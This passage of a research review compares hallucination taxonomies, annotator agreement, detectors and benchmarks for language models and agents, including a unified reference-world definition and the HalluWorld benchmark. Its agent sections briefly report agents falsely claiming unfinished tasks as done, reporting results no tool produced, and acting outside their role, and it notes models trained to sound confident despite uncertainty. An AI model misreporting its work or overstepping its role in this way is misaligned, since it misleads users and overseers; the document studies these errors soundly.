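| Bang and colleagues | yes | false claims that the prompt supports; many outdated facts; clashes within an answer | which reference the claim fails against |

Ji and colleagues' classes overlap the least, because a claim can't both contradict the source and concern something the source doesn't cover. A source that contradicts itself would cause problems for every scheme. The tradeoff is the gaps in their column of the first table. Some of the gaps in Bang and colleagues' scheme are deliberate, since they want a separate category for outdated facts.

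Huang and colleagues' scheme covers the most types of hallucination, but it sorts them on a different basis at each level. They divide faithfulness errors by whether the output departs from the instruction, the supplied text or its own logic. They divide factuality errors into claims that contradict real-world facts and claims that can't be verified against them, then divide the contradictions by whether a name or a relation is wrong. Alansari and Luqman add that a factuality hallucination may be either intrinsic or extrinsic, so one scheme's labels can't simply be converted into another's.

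Overlap between labels can be useful. The age in C conflicts with both the note and the model's own arithmetic, and a tester who records both faults learns more than one who has to choose. Overlap becomes a problem when someone calculates each label's percentage of all errors, because each error must then be counted only once.

The summary of Cossio's taxonomy lists fourteen types of hallucination. The first four are intrinsic, extrinsic, factuality and faithfulness hallucinations, which overlap. The rest include logical errors, temporal errors, ethical violations, "nonsensical" responses, and types specific to writing code and describing images. Some of these depend on what the output conflicts with, while others depend on the subject matter, the harm done or the task.

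As a result, many errors fit several types, and some examples appear under surprising ones. Cossio lists the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016 as a temporal error, but Murakami has never won it, so changing the date would not make the claim true. Zhang and colleagues use the answer about the NBA that switches from Silver to Stern to illustrate conflict with earlier output. Cossio uses it as an example of a nonsensical response, a type defined as completely irrelevant to the prompt. The answer is not completely irrelevant, since the user had asked about the NBA commissioner and Stern used to be one. Output D would fit at least six of the fourteen types. Its conflicts with the note and with itself fit the intrinsic, faithfulness, contextual and logical types, and its wrong year fits the factuality and factual error types.

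Cossio also reports shares from earlier work, in which logical errors make up 19% of hallucinations, temporal errors 12% and ethical violations 6%. These shares are hard to interpret because some outputs fit more than one category. For example, ChatGPT generated a false accusation of bribery against a mayor who had been the whistleblower. Cossio counts this as an ethical violation, but it is equally a factual error. Without a rule for such cases, a different annotator could get quite different shares from the same outputs.

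Chaturvedi and colleagues use a similar mixture of factual, logical, temporal and ethical types, along with contextual irrelevance. They decline to say how common each type is because the studies behind these types use incompatible definitions, prompts and subjects, and that seems the right decision.

A list like Cossio's is still useful as a reminder of what to look for. A hospital or a law firm should care more about an invented defamatory claim than about a wrong release date. But harm is better recorded in a separate column from the type of error, because any type can be harmful or harmless.

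A newer scheme by Kim and colleagues sorts wrong answers by whether rewording the question ever produces the right one, rather than by what the output conflicts with. Its rules give each wrong answer exactly one label, so its categories don't overlap. When Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, 19 ranked the distinction between a model lacking a fact and misapplying it as the most important dimension. None of the four older schemes makes this distinction. However, the newer scheme needs a question with a known right answer, so it can't label the 61 painters.

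### Which scheme for which purpose

For summaries, translations and descriptions of data, Ji and colleagues' two classes, contradicting the source and adding to it, are usually enough. The source is obvious, and the difference between the classes matters to anyone correcting the text. According to Belikova and Rykov, the summarisation benchmark FaithBench also labels some hallucinations "benign" and others "unwanted", a distinction testers can use where some additions are welcome. A newspaper editor might accept the added title "European Commission President" as benign but cut an invented quotation.

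An editor who wants to know which words to change may need a scheme made for the task. Belikova and Rykov give the example of FRANK, which divides errors in summaries into types such as a wrong verb, a wrong entity or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. These labels don't help much in deciding whether a claim is true, and they don't transfer well to other kinds of text.

Zhang and colleagues' scheme suits long conversations because it has a separate class for conflicts with earlier output. Huang and colleagues' scheme is better for a first look at a general chatbot's mistakes, when the tester doesn't yet know whether they involve facts, documents, instructions or reasoning. With either scheme, the tester should allow several labels per claim.

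Bang and colleagues' scheme is mainly for developers. Someone who can search the training data, or a good substitute, can use the scheme to decide whether a model needs to abstain more often or needs newer information. It is a poor choice for telling the public how often a model is wrong.

For short factual questions without a document, the tester should check whether the answer is true, and this is where a mismatch between purpose and scheme is easiest to overlook. Many tests supply a brief reference answer for each question, and a program compares the model's answer with it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two rules the program might follow. If R is the reference answer, then a model's answer is a hallucination

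- by the faithfulness rule, if R fails to support at least one of its claims;
- by the correctness rule, if R contradicts at least one of its claims, or if at least one specific claim is untrue.

Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower was completed, R is "1889", and the model answers "1889, in time for the World's Fair". The answer passes the correctness rule because the addition is true, but fails the faithfulness rule because R doesn't mention the fair. The two rules give the same result when an answer is right and adds nothing, when it is wrong, and when it adds something false.

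The correctness rule depends on R being right. If R is the user's mistaken note, A would fail the rule because it contradicts the note, and B would fail because it is untrue.

Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers by the correctness rule, then used seven language models to judge the same answers. For most pairs of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more closely with people when its prompt described correctness instead of faithfulness, and a smaller share of its errors were false alarms. A tester who wants to know whether answers are true therefore has to include that criterion in the judge's prompt, because a judge that looks only for support in the reference will mark models down for adding true details.

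## Whether people and detectors can apply the categories

A classification scheme is useful only if people who apply it to the same output usually choose the same labels. Many studies give readers no way to tell whether people agreed. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 evaluations in which people looked for hallucinations, all from leading conferences and journals on language processing. The source text was by far the most common reference. Seven evaluations checked output against outside knowledge, and for 11 the surveyors couldn't tell what the reference was. One set of instructions told evaluators to give an answer the bad score "even if there is one stuff that is not correct", and to give gibberish the same score.

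Twenty-seven of the evaluations reported no figure for agreement between annotators. Of the rest, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and only two low, by the survey's cut-offs. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers who got poor agreement left it out, perhaps because they feared reviewers would reject the paper. If so, agreement is worse than the published figures suggest.

### Agreement beyond chance

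The figures that do appear need some care. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 claims and each marks ten as hallucinations. Both mark the same five, and there are 85 that neither marks, so they agree on 90%. That sounds good, but two people who each marked ten claims at random would agree on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

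Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. If each annotator had marked 50 claims and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The same raw agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability for a rare type of error than for a common one.

Annotators can agree very well on whether an answer is a hallucination when they have the right answer. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators labelled answers from 17 models using verified answers and evidence, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. They also had a clear rule for a common borderline case, counting a wrong answer that admits uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination.

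Agreement falls when annotators also have to name the type. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors in answers to 4,000 Arabic questions into five broad types and 22 narrow ones. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad type and 0.80 for the narrow type. The hard distinctions were between unsupported claims, citation mismatches, wrong source attributions and over-specific additions. For example, an answer that credits a saying to the wrong book seems to fit the definitions of both "citation mismatch" and "wrong source attribution". These kappas are probably too high, because the second group of annotators reviewed the first group's labels instead of starting from scratch, which makes it easy to accept a plausible label.

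*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) avoided that problem by hiding the intended label from annotators, and still reported an average kappa of 0.83. But the annotators saw each text beside a version with an error edited into it, so they could find the error by comparing the two. They also had only three types to choose from.

*HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, used 12 types. Three people each judged whether the labels on 100 test items were correct, and pairs of them gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of the items. They typically agreed that a passage was wrong but sometimes disagreed about the type. The study treats the labels as high-quality because at least two of the three people approved 86% of them. However, each person approved 76 or 80 of the 100 items, so pairs would agree on 66% to 68% of the items by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance,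 works out at about 0.25 for the best pair and almost zero for the worst.

Software agents give even more room for disagreement. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, collected 225 records of agents working on industrial maintenance tasks. Their scheme has five types:

- factual: a claim that the data contradict;
- referential: a mention of something that never came up in the earlier steps;
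- logical: a conclusion that doesn't follow;
- procedural: a required step that the agent skipped or made up;
- scope: an action outside the agent's role.

A language model and a human reviewer labelled each record separately. On 78.6% of records, they agreed about whether there was a hallucination (kappa 0.456). Where both found one, they chose the same set of types only 58.2% of the time. Kappa was 0.211 for logical errors and 0.176 for referential errors.

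Some of this disagreement may come from the definitions. The model's prompt described referential errors as mentions of things that "do not exist", which leaves out real things that never came up. The prompt also described scope errors as answering a different question, which isn't the same as acting outside a role. The model and the people may have used the same words for different categories.

Of the records with hallucinations, 48.7% had more than one type. In one, a program for finding anomalies in a cooling unit returned nothing, but the final answer still reported anomalies. This hallucination is procedural, because the answer treats a failed step as complete, and also factual, because no program had detected the anomalies it reports.

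### Why careful readers differ

Clearer definitions would help in some cases, but not all. Ehud Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* describes cases from several studies where a yes-or-no label is too simple.

One basketball report gave Marc Gasol's points for the Grizzlies, followed by the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15, which he had scored for the other team. The statement is literally true, but most readers would wrongly infer that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would count any such statement as a hallucination. That makes sense from the reader's point of view, but annotators then have to agree on what readers will infer, which varies, since a fan who knew Thomas's team wouldn't be misled.

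Another report said a team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage. Some annotators took the word to mean three players and others two, so they reached different verdicts from the same statistics. A glossary would settle that disagreement, but it would help less when a tourist attraction 10 km away is described as "close", because 10 km is close by car but not on foot.

Another problem is that the categories don't record severity. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient could get the wrong treatment, whereas the same error about the patient's wife would probably do no harm. Both are hallucinations, but Reiter points out that a system with more errors can be better if fewer of them do damage. Recording severity would show this, but it would add another judgement on which annotators can differ.

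Annotators also disagree about where an error starts and stops. Belikova and Rykov looked at 154 English answers in which several people had marked the hallucinated words, and compared each person's marks with those of the majority of the others. People mostly marked the same part of the answer, but seldom exactly the same words. The agreement score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.653 for overlapping characters and 0.288 for identical passages.

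Some errors don't fit the scheme. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) applied an existing taxonomy to AI tools' answers about sets of documents and had to code some hallucinations as "miscellaneous". It then developed new categories for journalism.

Schmidtová and colleagues argue that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean bad annotation, because the task may be ambiguous. That seems right for "close" and "frontcourt". The argument is weaker when two categories overlap by definition, because whoever wrote the scheme could have removed the overlap.

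### How common each type is

Bekhouche and colleagues' annotators marked 2,419 errors in the 4,000 answers. Of these, 58.9% were factual contradictions, 27.4% context inconsistencies, 11.1% factual fabrications, 1.5% nonsensical or irrelevant responses, and 1.1% logical inconsistencies.

The questions mostly asked for facts, and answers averaged about 30 words, so the answers contained little reasoning. The low rate of logical errors therefore doesn't show that language models rarely make them. Wrong inferences were far more common in the study of temporal-logic-based reasoning described earlier.

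The mix of errors also varies greatly by subject. Factual contradictions made up 92.6% of the errors in science, 79.8% in history and 59.1% in geography. Fabrications were unusually common in geography, at 28.7%. In Islamic knowledge, 60.9% of the errors were context inconsistencies, many of which concern verses, books and authorities. The overall figure of 58.9% therefore depends on the test including 1,000 questions from each subject.

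Huang and colleagues also use "context inconsistency" differently, for departures from the supplied text, and these questions came without any. Bekhouche and colleagues use the term for wrong citations and for claims that their verified evidence doesn't support. Huang and colleagues would call much of this a factuality error. Even the 1.1% includes "false negation", or denying something true, which many people would call a factual contradiction.

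All the answers came from one model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, so the corpus can't show how much the shares vary between models. Badave and colleagues' results suggest that they do. Across their six models, procedural errors were the most common type, at 38.5%, but one model made scope errors in 18 of its 27 hallucinated records.

### When one type replaces another

The mix can change even within one model. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The journal requirement made this harder, because much of the best-known work on these topics appeared at conferences. The prompt required complete details for every article and didn't allow the model to say it didn't know. Niimi ran each model with reasoning on and off (or, for Gemini, at its minimum), and students looked up every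 reference.

| Result | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, on | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real paper, openly given as a conference paper or preprint | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| real paper, falsely given as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| no such paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| everything else | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

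The first row contains failures to follow the instruction, and the next two contain false claims. With reasoning on, failures to follow the instruction became much rarer and false claims became more common. For example, one reasoning model attributed "Autoformer", a well-known NeurIPS conference paper, to an IEEE journal and invented volume and page numbers. The rise in papers that don't exist was statistically significant only for Gemini.

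Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations with distortions that are harder to detect. The data only partly support this. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other three, and it should consist of real journal articles, though some of their details may be wrong. It accounts for 52.8 of the 61.6 percentage points by which GPT-5.2's violations fell, and 28 of the 40 for Gemini. So reasoning usually replaced a conference paper with the kind of article the user wanted.

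The rates of the different types don't rise and fall together. A tester who counted only failures to follow instructions would report a large improvement, while one who counted only false references would report roughly twice as many as before. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, where a model can list six articles instead of ten or add a note that most of the famous papers aren't in journals.

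### A detector with eleven categories

If people find the types hard to apply, a program trained on their labels will probably struggle too. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that names the type of hallucination, marks the hallucinated words and suggests a correction. Its categories extend Huang and colleagues' scheme. The last column gives the main version's F1 score, out of 100, on the researchers' own test.

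| Category | What it covers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| task type inconsistency | doing a different task from the one requested | 63 |
| task requirement inconsistency | wrong format, length, subject or tone | 47 |
| contradiction with input content | contradicting the supplied text | 71 |
| baseless information | unsupported additions, where the task forbids them | 85 |
| information omission | missing details, where the task requires them | 71 |
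| contradiction within output content | contradictory statements or flawed reasoning | 74 |
| structural incoherence | repetitive or disjointed text | 90 |
| factual recall error | a single wrong fact | 36 |
| factual inference error | incomplete or confused facts, such as mixing up people or periods | 27 |
| fabricated entity | a person, thing or concept that doesn't exist | 81 |
| fictional attribution | an unverifiable claim or quotation about something real | 70 |

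The detector did best on structural incoherence, which need not involve a false claim. It did worst on ordinary factual mistakes, finding only 21 of the 66 recall errors and nine of the 54 inference errors, and it often labelled the rest as free of hallucination. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of background knowledge, which is plausible for a model with 14 billion parameters and no reference source to consult. Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage raised the score for inference errors from 27 to 52, but the score for recall errors only from 36 to 38.

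The detector also confused recall errors with inference errors, and contradictions of the input with contradictions within the output. The first confusion arises partly because the scheme's categories overlap. For example, naming Urraca instead of Dulce as the mother of Afonso II could fit either category, since it is a single wrong fact and also mixes up two people.

Xu and colleagues report that the detector was right 89.1% of the time about whether a text contained a hallucination. They report 83.1% for identifying the exact category, counting "no hallucination" as a category, though their results for the separate categories imply about 76%. GPT-4o, given descriptions of the categories and two examples, got 40.3%.

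These results come from artificial errors. GPT-4o inserted a specified type of hallucination into correct texts and then filtered its own output. This gave the researchers about 90,000 training examples with labels fixed in advance. When they checked a sample for the test set, two annotators agreed on 80.6% of the items, and only 66.4% fully met the definitions. The researchers edited or dropped the rest. Nobody checked or corrected the training examples this way, so many of them probably have the wrong label.

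On FaithBench, which contains real summaries by language models, the detector's balanced accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained only to answer yes or no reached 57.7%, slightly above GPT-4o. The researchers tested the detector's choice of type only on their own data, so nobody knows how well it would sort natural errors. The detector can also mark only one passage per text, but 22.1% of the hallucinated answers in Bekhouche and colleagues' corpus contain more than one error.

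### False answers that look right

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, offers a reason plain factual errors are hard to detect from the text alone. Many detectors convert sentences into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are similar when the sentences use similar words in similar contexts. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally natural answers to a question about Australia's capital, so their embeddings don't show which is true.

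Marín tested this on TruthfulQA's pairs of true and false answers. Comparing embeddings scored 0.365, where 0.5 is chance, and a model trained to judge whether one text implies another scored 0.311, so both tended to favour the false answer. Marín attributes this to the true answers being longer and more hedged, while the misconceptions are short and confidently worded.

Such detectors can look much better on other tests. In pairs from HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers, the true answer was closer to the question 88–97% of the time. To get false answers that nobody had asked a model to invent, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory. With these answers, the rate dropped to 69–78%.

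Marín suspects that text written under instructions to be false carries traces of those instructions. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote deliberately false answers to the same 212 questions, and the rate for those was 73–76%, about the same as for the human-written ones. A simpler explanation is that HaluEval's false answers are unusually different from its true ones. Either way, a high score on HaluEval is weak evidence that a detector can catch subtler errors.

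### Uncertainty and the choice of reference

Other detectors, such as semantic entropy, look for signs that the model was unsure. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tested 46 such measures on three small, old models. One test used RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied text, where people had marked the passages in each answer that the text contradicted or didn't support. The other three tests, from HalluLens, covered recall and invented names.

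On average, every family of measures did better than chance on HalluLens's short factual questions, but the families were much closer to chance on RAGTruth. A measure that did well on one test often did badly on another. The study compared rankings of the measures using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.09 to 0.13 across different tests of the same model, and was between 0.30 and 0.71 across different models on the same test.

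Uncertainty is a poor guide to faithfulness, probably because a model can be quite certain of a claim that the supplied text doesn't support, such as one it learned in training. *The Map of Misbelief* similarly found that semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic errors, while measures based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, seemed more sensitive to contradictions and gaps in the prompt.

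Answer length explains some of these results. For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, the number of tokens in the answer was the best signal, with a score of 0.75. The share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. RAGTruth's answers are also far longer than those to the short factual questions, so the gap between the two tests may be partly due to length as well as to the reference.

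RAGTruth also labels whether a passage contradicts the supplied text or merely lacks support in it, and the measures ranked in much the same order on both kinds of error. Their ranking depended less on Ji and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors than on whether the model was working from a document or from memory.

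## Defining hallucination by stating the reference explicitly

A detector's score, like an annotator's label, is hard to interpret without knowing what the tester compared the output with. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, which appeared in December 2025 and in a revised version in 2026, Liu and colleagues argue that every definition already assumes some source of truth, usually without spelling out what it is. They don't recommend one source over the others. They want anyone who reports a hallucination to state three things first:

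- the reference world, which is whatever counts as true for the task, such as an article, an encyclopedia or the current state of a web page;
- the view, which is the part of that world the model can see;
- the conflict policy, which determines which source wins when two disagree.

### The formula

Liu and colleagues write the reference world as W = (S, H, R). S is the set of states the world could be in, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, conversation, logs), and R contains the rules for which states and histories can go together. For an input x, the view is V(W, x) and the policy is P. A truth function T takes one claim c and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". If C(y) is the set of claims in the output y that a user can observe, then

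y hallucinates with respect to (W, P) if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

where T depends on W and P. In words, an output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false in the chosen world under the chosen policy.

For the Eiffel Tower answers, the result depends on the policy. If the user's note overrides everything else, "1889" is a hallucination and "1899" is not. If established facts override the note, the reverse is true. The answer that gives both years is a hallucination under either policy. The formula therefore doesn't settle whether "1899" is a hallucination, but it makes the choice of policy explicit, so readers can dispute that choice instead of the word.

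The view does not appear in the final condition, so a model can hallucinate about something it had no way of knowing. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the model names Haruki Murakami. The model has no documents, so its view is empty, but the answer is still a hallucination because it is false in the real world. "Tokyo", the outdated answer about the latest Summer Olympics, is a hallucination if the reference world is today's sporting record, but not if the tester freezes the reference at the model's training cut-off. Bang and colleagues' rule that support from any part of the training data is enough also fits this definition, as a very lenient conflict policy.

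### Fiction and a missing button

Fiction shows why the tester has to choose which world to check a claim against before judging it. Suppose a user asks whether Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street. "Yes" is correct for a reader asking about Conan Doyle's stories, but wrong for someone compiling a list of real Victorian residents, because London's historical records show no such resident.

Liu and colleagues give a similar case in which a user says Freedonia is on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The model has retrieved a document describing Freedonia as a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup* with no real capital. It answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues apply a policy that documents override the model's memory, so they mark the capital and its location false. They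 mark the population "unknown" because nobody knows the population in the fictional world.

The last two claims get different results for no clear reason. Neither the city nor the country exists, so the city's location and the country's population have no real-world answer. Liu and colleagues seem to have judged the city against the real world and the population against the film. Stating the reference is supposed to prevent this kind of switch, so applying the definition evidently takes more care than the formula suggests.

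Their web page example extends the definition to agents, which act as well as write. A user tells an agent to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The page's code contains two text boxes, a "Confirm Payment" button and a "Cancel" button. The agent issues a command to click "submit-btn" and writes that it will click the Submit button.

A command is neither true nor false, so the tester first has to work out what it implies, which here is that a button with that name exists. Both this claim and the agent's written claim are false in the reference world, which is the page's code. The user's instruction also implies that there is a Submit button, so Liu and colleagues set a policy that the code overrides the instruction.

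They separate this error from a planning error, where the agent has correct beliefs but chooses the wrong action, and from an instruction-following error, where it has correct beliefs but ignores the goal. The distinction is sensible in principle, but it can be hard to apply. If the agent clicks "Cancel", it may have planned badly, or it may have believed that "Cancel" submits the form. The tester can count a false claim if the agent writes down that belief, but if it clicks without explanation, there is no obvious false claim, since the button exists. An agent could therefore seem to hallucinate less because it explains itself less.

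### Whether the older definitions fit

Liu and colleagues regard the earlier definitions as instances of one template, and some of them do fit it. Ji and colleagues' intrinsic hallucinations are claims that are false when the source is the reference world. Most of Zhang and colleagues' fact-conflicting hallucinations are false when the reference is the real world.

The truth function returns "unknown" for unsupported claims such as the vaccine trials in China that a summary added to its source article, or the 61 painters of the Eiffel Tower. The formula therefore doesn't classify these claims as hallucinations, though Ji and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues count such additions.

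A tester can count unsupported claims as hallucinations by treating anything the source doesn't mention as false. One of Liu and colleagues' examples comes close to this. An article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and that its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply problems. A summary adds that Smith praised the company's strong performance. Liu and colleagues mark this false because it contradicts the explanation for the shortfall, but an executive could easily do both in one speech. The verdict follows more easily from a rule they attach to the example, that the article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events", because a complete description would have included any such praise.

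This repair labels both contradictions and additions "false", so Ji and colleagues' distinction between them is lost. It also counts unsupported negative claims as true. If we assume there are no trials in China because the article mentions none, a summary stating that China has not started any would count as true, though the article supports it no better than the original addition.

Counting a claim as a hallucination because the reference doesn't mention it works best when the reference is complete. *HEAL* (2025), a study of agents that control a robot or a simulated body, counts any mention of an object that isn't in the scene description as a hallucination. That is reasonable if the description is a full inventory of the room, although on a literal reading "there is no knife here" would also count. A photograph is a less complete reference. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of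 Electric Sheep?* (2026) accept "This is a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but generally treat "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the picture shows an ordinary tropical beach. The beach may well be in Thailand, and Liu and colleagues' truth function would return "unknown" for this claim. Ramesh and colleagues similarly count any claim that the training data don't support as a hallucination, whether or not anything contradicts it.

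The formula also covers self-contradiction only partly. If an answer gives 61 painters in one paragraph and 58 in another, at least one number is wrong. But the truth function takes one claim at a time and returns "unknown" for both, so neither counts as a hallucination under the formula. If the numbers were in separate turns of a conversation, a tester could treat the first turn as part of the history and reject the second number. The formula does not cover omissions, because it applies only to claims in the output.

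### Other definitions for agents

The claim of unity is hardest to defend in work on agents, because some researchers count errors as hallucinations that Liu and colleagues exclude. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the interaction, or what the agent observes of its environment. In one case, an agent has to tell two people about their invalid passwords. It finishes with Mike Chen and tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails. Although the screen still shows the chat with Mike, the agent sends him the message meant for Mark. This fits the unified definition well, since the agent's action implies that it is in Mark's chat.

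Another case fits the definition less well. A colleague asks an agent which department organised a meeting, but nothing in the agent's instructions or history contains the answer. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was the Engineering department. *MIRAGE-Bench* counts this as hallucination, but if the reference world is only what the agent was given, the claim is "unknown". The benchmark also counts actions that go beyond the task's limits, but Liu and colleagues would call these instruction-following errors if the agent's beliefs were correct. Neither counts bad planning alone as hallucination.

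*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) also counts misunderstood goals and sub-tasks done in the wrong order as hallucinations. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) includes missing and unnecessary tool uses, and has a category for incorrect messages from the user. But an unnecessary search may waste money without implying anything false. *AgentHallu* labels a whole run by its final answer, so a run with a false claim in the middle and a correct final answer doesn't count as hallucinated. The unified definition counts that run as hallucinated if the user can see the false claim.

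The categories in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, are closer to the formula. They include claiming to have finished an unfinished task and claiming an action that isn't in the log. Both claims are false if the reference world is a complete log. But another category covers invented names, times and web addresses that have no basis in the log or the user's request. These, again, may be unsupported rather than false.

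Liu and colleagues have therefore produced a common way to describe the older definitions, but their formula doesn't cover all of them. It would come closer if testers also stated whether "unknown" counts as failure, as they already have to state which source takes precedence.

### False beliefs and false output

Liu and colleagues count only false pictures of the world as hallucinations, hence their paper's subtitle, "It's the World Model, Stupid". They exclude poor plans and incentive errors, where a model may represent its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway.

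The formula can't make this distinction because it has no term for what the model believes or why it wrote the claim. A false birthday counts as a hallucination whether the model learned it or guessed it. Liu and colleagues accept something close to this later in the paper, when they write that a model with an excellent internal world model could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. This contradicts the restriction of hallucination to false beliefs.

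The formula is the better part of the proposal because a tester can apply it without examining the model's internals. The hypothesis that false beliefs cause hallucinations needs separate evidence.

Kim and colleagues propose a rival single definition of hallucination as a wrong answer that the model gives confidently. They argue that fluency is no longer a useful criterion because nearly all model output is fluent, whereas an expression of doubt warns the reader to check. In their survey of 24 researchers who had published on hallucination, 23 agreed that it should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, though only four reported doing so in their own work. Of the 91 papers they audited, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

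The two definitions differ over an answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July". Kim and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hedged claims may need separate rules but don't supply any. The definitions can be combined, because Kim and colleagues still need a reference answer to decide what is wrong. The reference would determine whether a claim is false, and a second label would record whether the model expressed doubt.

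### Replies to rival views

Liu and colleagues also argue that calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, can't correct a wrong picture of the world. They are replying to researchers who see hallucination mainly as a calibration problem, such as Kalai and colleagues, who blame tests that reward guessing. If an agent's internal model of a page leaves out a Submit button that is really there, a well-calibrated agent may say that it doesn't know how to continue. It then avoids a false statement but still fails the task.

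This is true, but by Liu and colleagues' own definition the agent hasn't hallucinated, so calibration has prevented the hallucination and left a different problem. The example shows that abstaining isn't enough to make an agent useful, which few people would dispute.

Their reply to the claim that retrieval can solve hallucination is stronger. Retrieval changes the view by showing the model more of the reference world, which helps when a document states the answer. The model can still misread the document or follow the wrong one when two conflict. Retrieval also helps little when the model has to infer the answer, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

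A third objection is that a common definition has no practical use because summaries, factual questions and agents need different fixes. Liu and colleagues answer that a common framework helps predict which fixes will work where, and explains how a model can become more faithful in summaries but less accurate about the world. Separate tests for faithfulness and factuality already explain how this can happen. The framework is more useful for its checklist, since benchmarks are easier to compare when they specify their world, view and policy.

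The checklist is hardest to complete for open questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these questions have no single complete reference world, and suggest using a limited, dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The test then measures agreement with that reference instead of absolute truth. They also acknowledge that choosing a policy can be subjective when sources disagree. A true answer still fails if the chosen reference is wrong, but readers can trace the error to that reference.

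### HalluWorld

The difficulty disappears in an artificial world, where the tester knows everything. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, built a benchmark on this idea, with several of the same researchers as the unified definition. It has three parts:

- **Grid worlds:** 839 questions about 33 simulated levels, where rooms contain things like balls, keys and doors, and some have fires, floods or rivers. The simulator supplies the answers.
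- **Chess:** 350 questions, mostly about positions reached by taking a real puzzle and playing 14 random legal moves, so that a model can't rely on remembered games. A chess program supplies the answers.
- **Terminal tasks:** 529 questions about logs of GPT-4o-mini attempting 110 software tasks by typing commands. The logs mostly run to between 30,000 and 60,000 characters.

Perception questions are about something in plain view, such as how many blue balls are in a room or whether White can capture a certain pawn. Memory questions require the model to track changes, for instance by counting captures over dozens of chess moves without seeing the board. Causal questions cover what an action would lead to, or which squares a flood will have covered after a few steps. In the grid and terminal parts, uncertainty questions test whether the model recognises that it can't know the answer. A further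 group combines several of these skills.

The benchmark also tests conflict policy. Some grid worlds contain notice boards with false information, and under the stated policy the agent should trust its own observations.

The researchers tested 15 models on the grid worlds, 18 on chess and 13 on terminal tasks, counting versions with thinking on and off separately. They ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which newer models have since overtaken. These are the hallucination rates for four of them, with thinking on for GPT-5.5 and Opus:

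| Part | Question | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | perception | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| Grid | memory | 5.9% | 3.8% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Grid | causal | 25.3% | 25.2% | 29.0% | 47.4% |
| Grid | uncertainty | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Chess | perception | 0.0% | 22.7% | 51.3% | 34.7% |
| Chess | memory | 0.0% | 2.1% | 91.7% | 54.2% |
| Chess | causal | 1.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% | 34.0% |
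| Terminal | perception | 0.9% | 9.5% | 35.2% | 57.1% |
| Terminal | memory | 2.8% | 10.2% | 34.3% | 49.1% |
| Terminal | causal | 0.9% | 10.4% | 35.9% | 56.6% |
| Terminal | uncertainty | 23.1% | 39.4% | 47.1% | 73.1% |

*HalluWorld* concludes that frontier models have nearly solved perception but still struggle with tracking changes and predicting consequences. The claim about perception is right for GPT-5.5 but overstates Opus's performance, since Opus got more than a fifth of the chess perception questions wrong. GPT-4o's 51.3% on these yes-or-no questions is about what random guessing would give.

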